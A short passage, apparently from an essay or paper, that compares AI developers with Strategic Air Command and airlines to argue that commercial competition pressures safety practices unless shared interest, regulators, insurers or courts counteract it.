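Finally, AI developers compete for customers and investors. Strategic Air Command had rivals in Moscow and in other parts of the American military, but it faced no commercial competition. Kroll and colleagues point to Boeing, which suppressed safety work on its 737 MAX under business pressure before two fatal crashes. Commercial competition therefore supports Sagan's version of normal accident theory, in which safety has to compete with other goals.

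Airlines compete with one another, yet commercial flying is very safe. Maas noted that companies in fields such as transport and health care share an interest in preventing accidents, which can lead even rivals to exchange lessons. AI developers have a similar interest if one company's accident would damage public trust in all of them. That interest is weaker when a company expects to gain a lasting advantage by being first, or when most of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers. In those cases, high-reliability practices are unlikely to last unless regulators, insurers or the courts make it expensive to sacrifice safety for speed.
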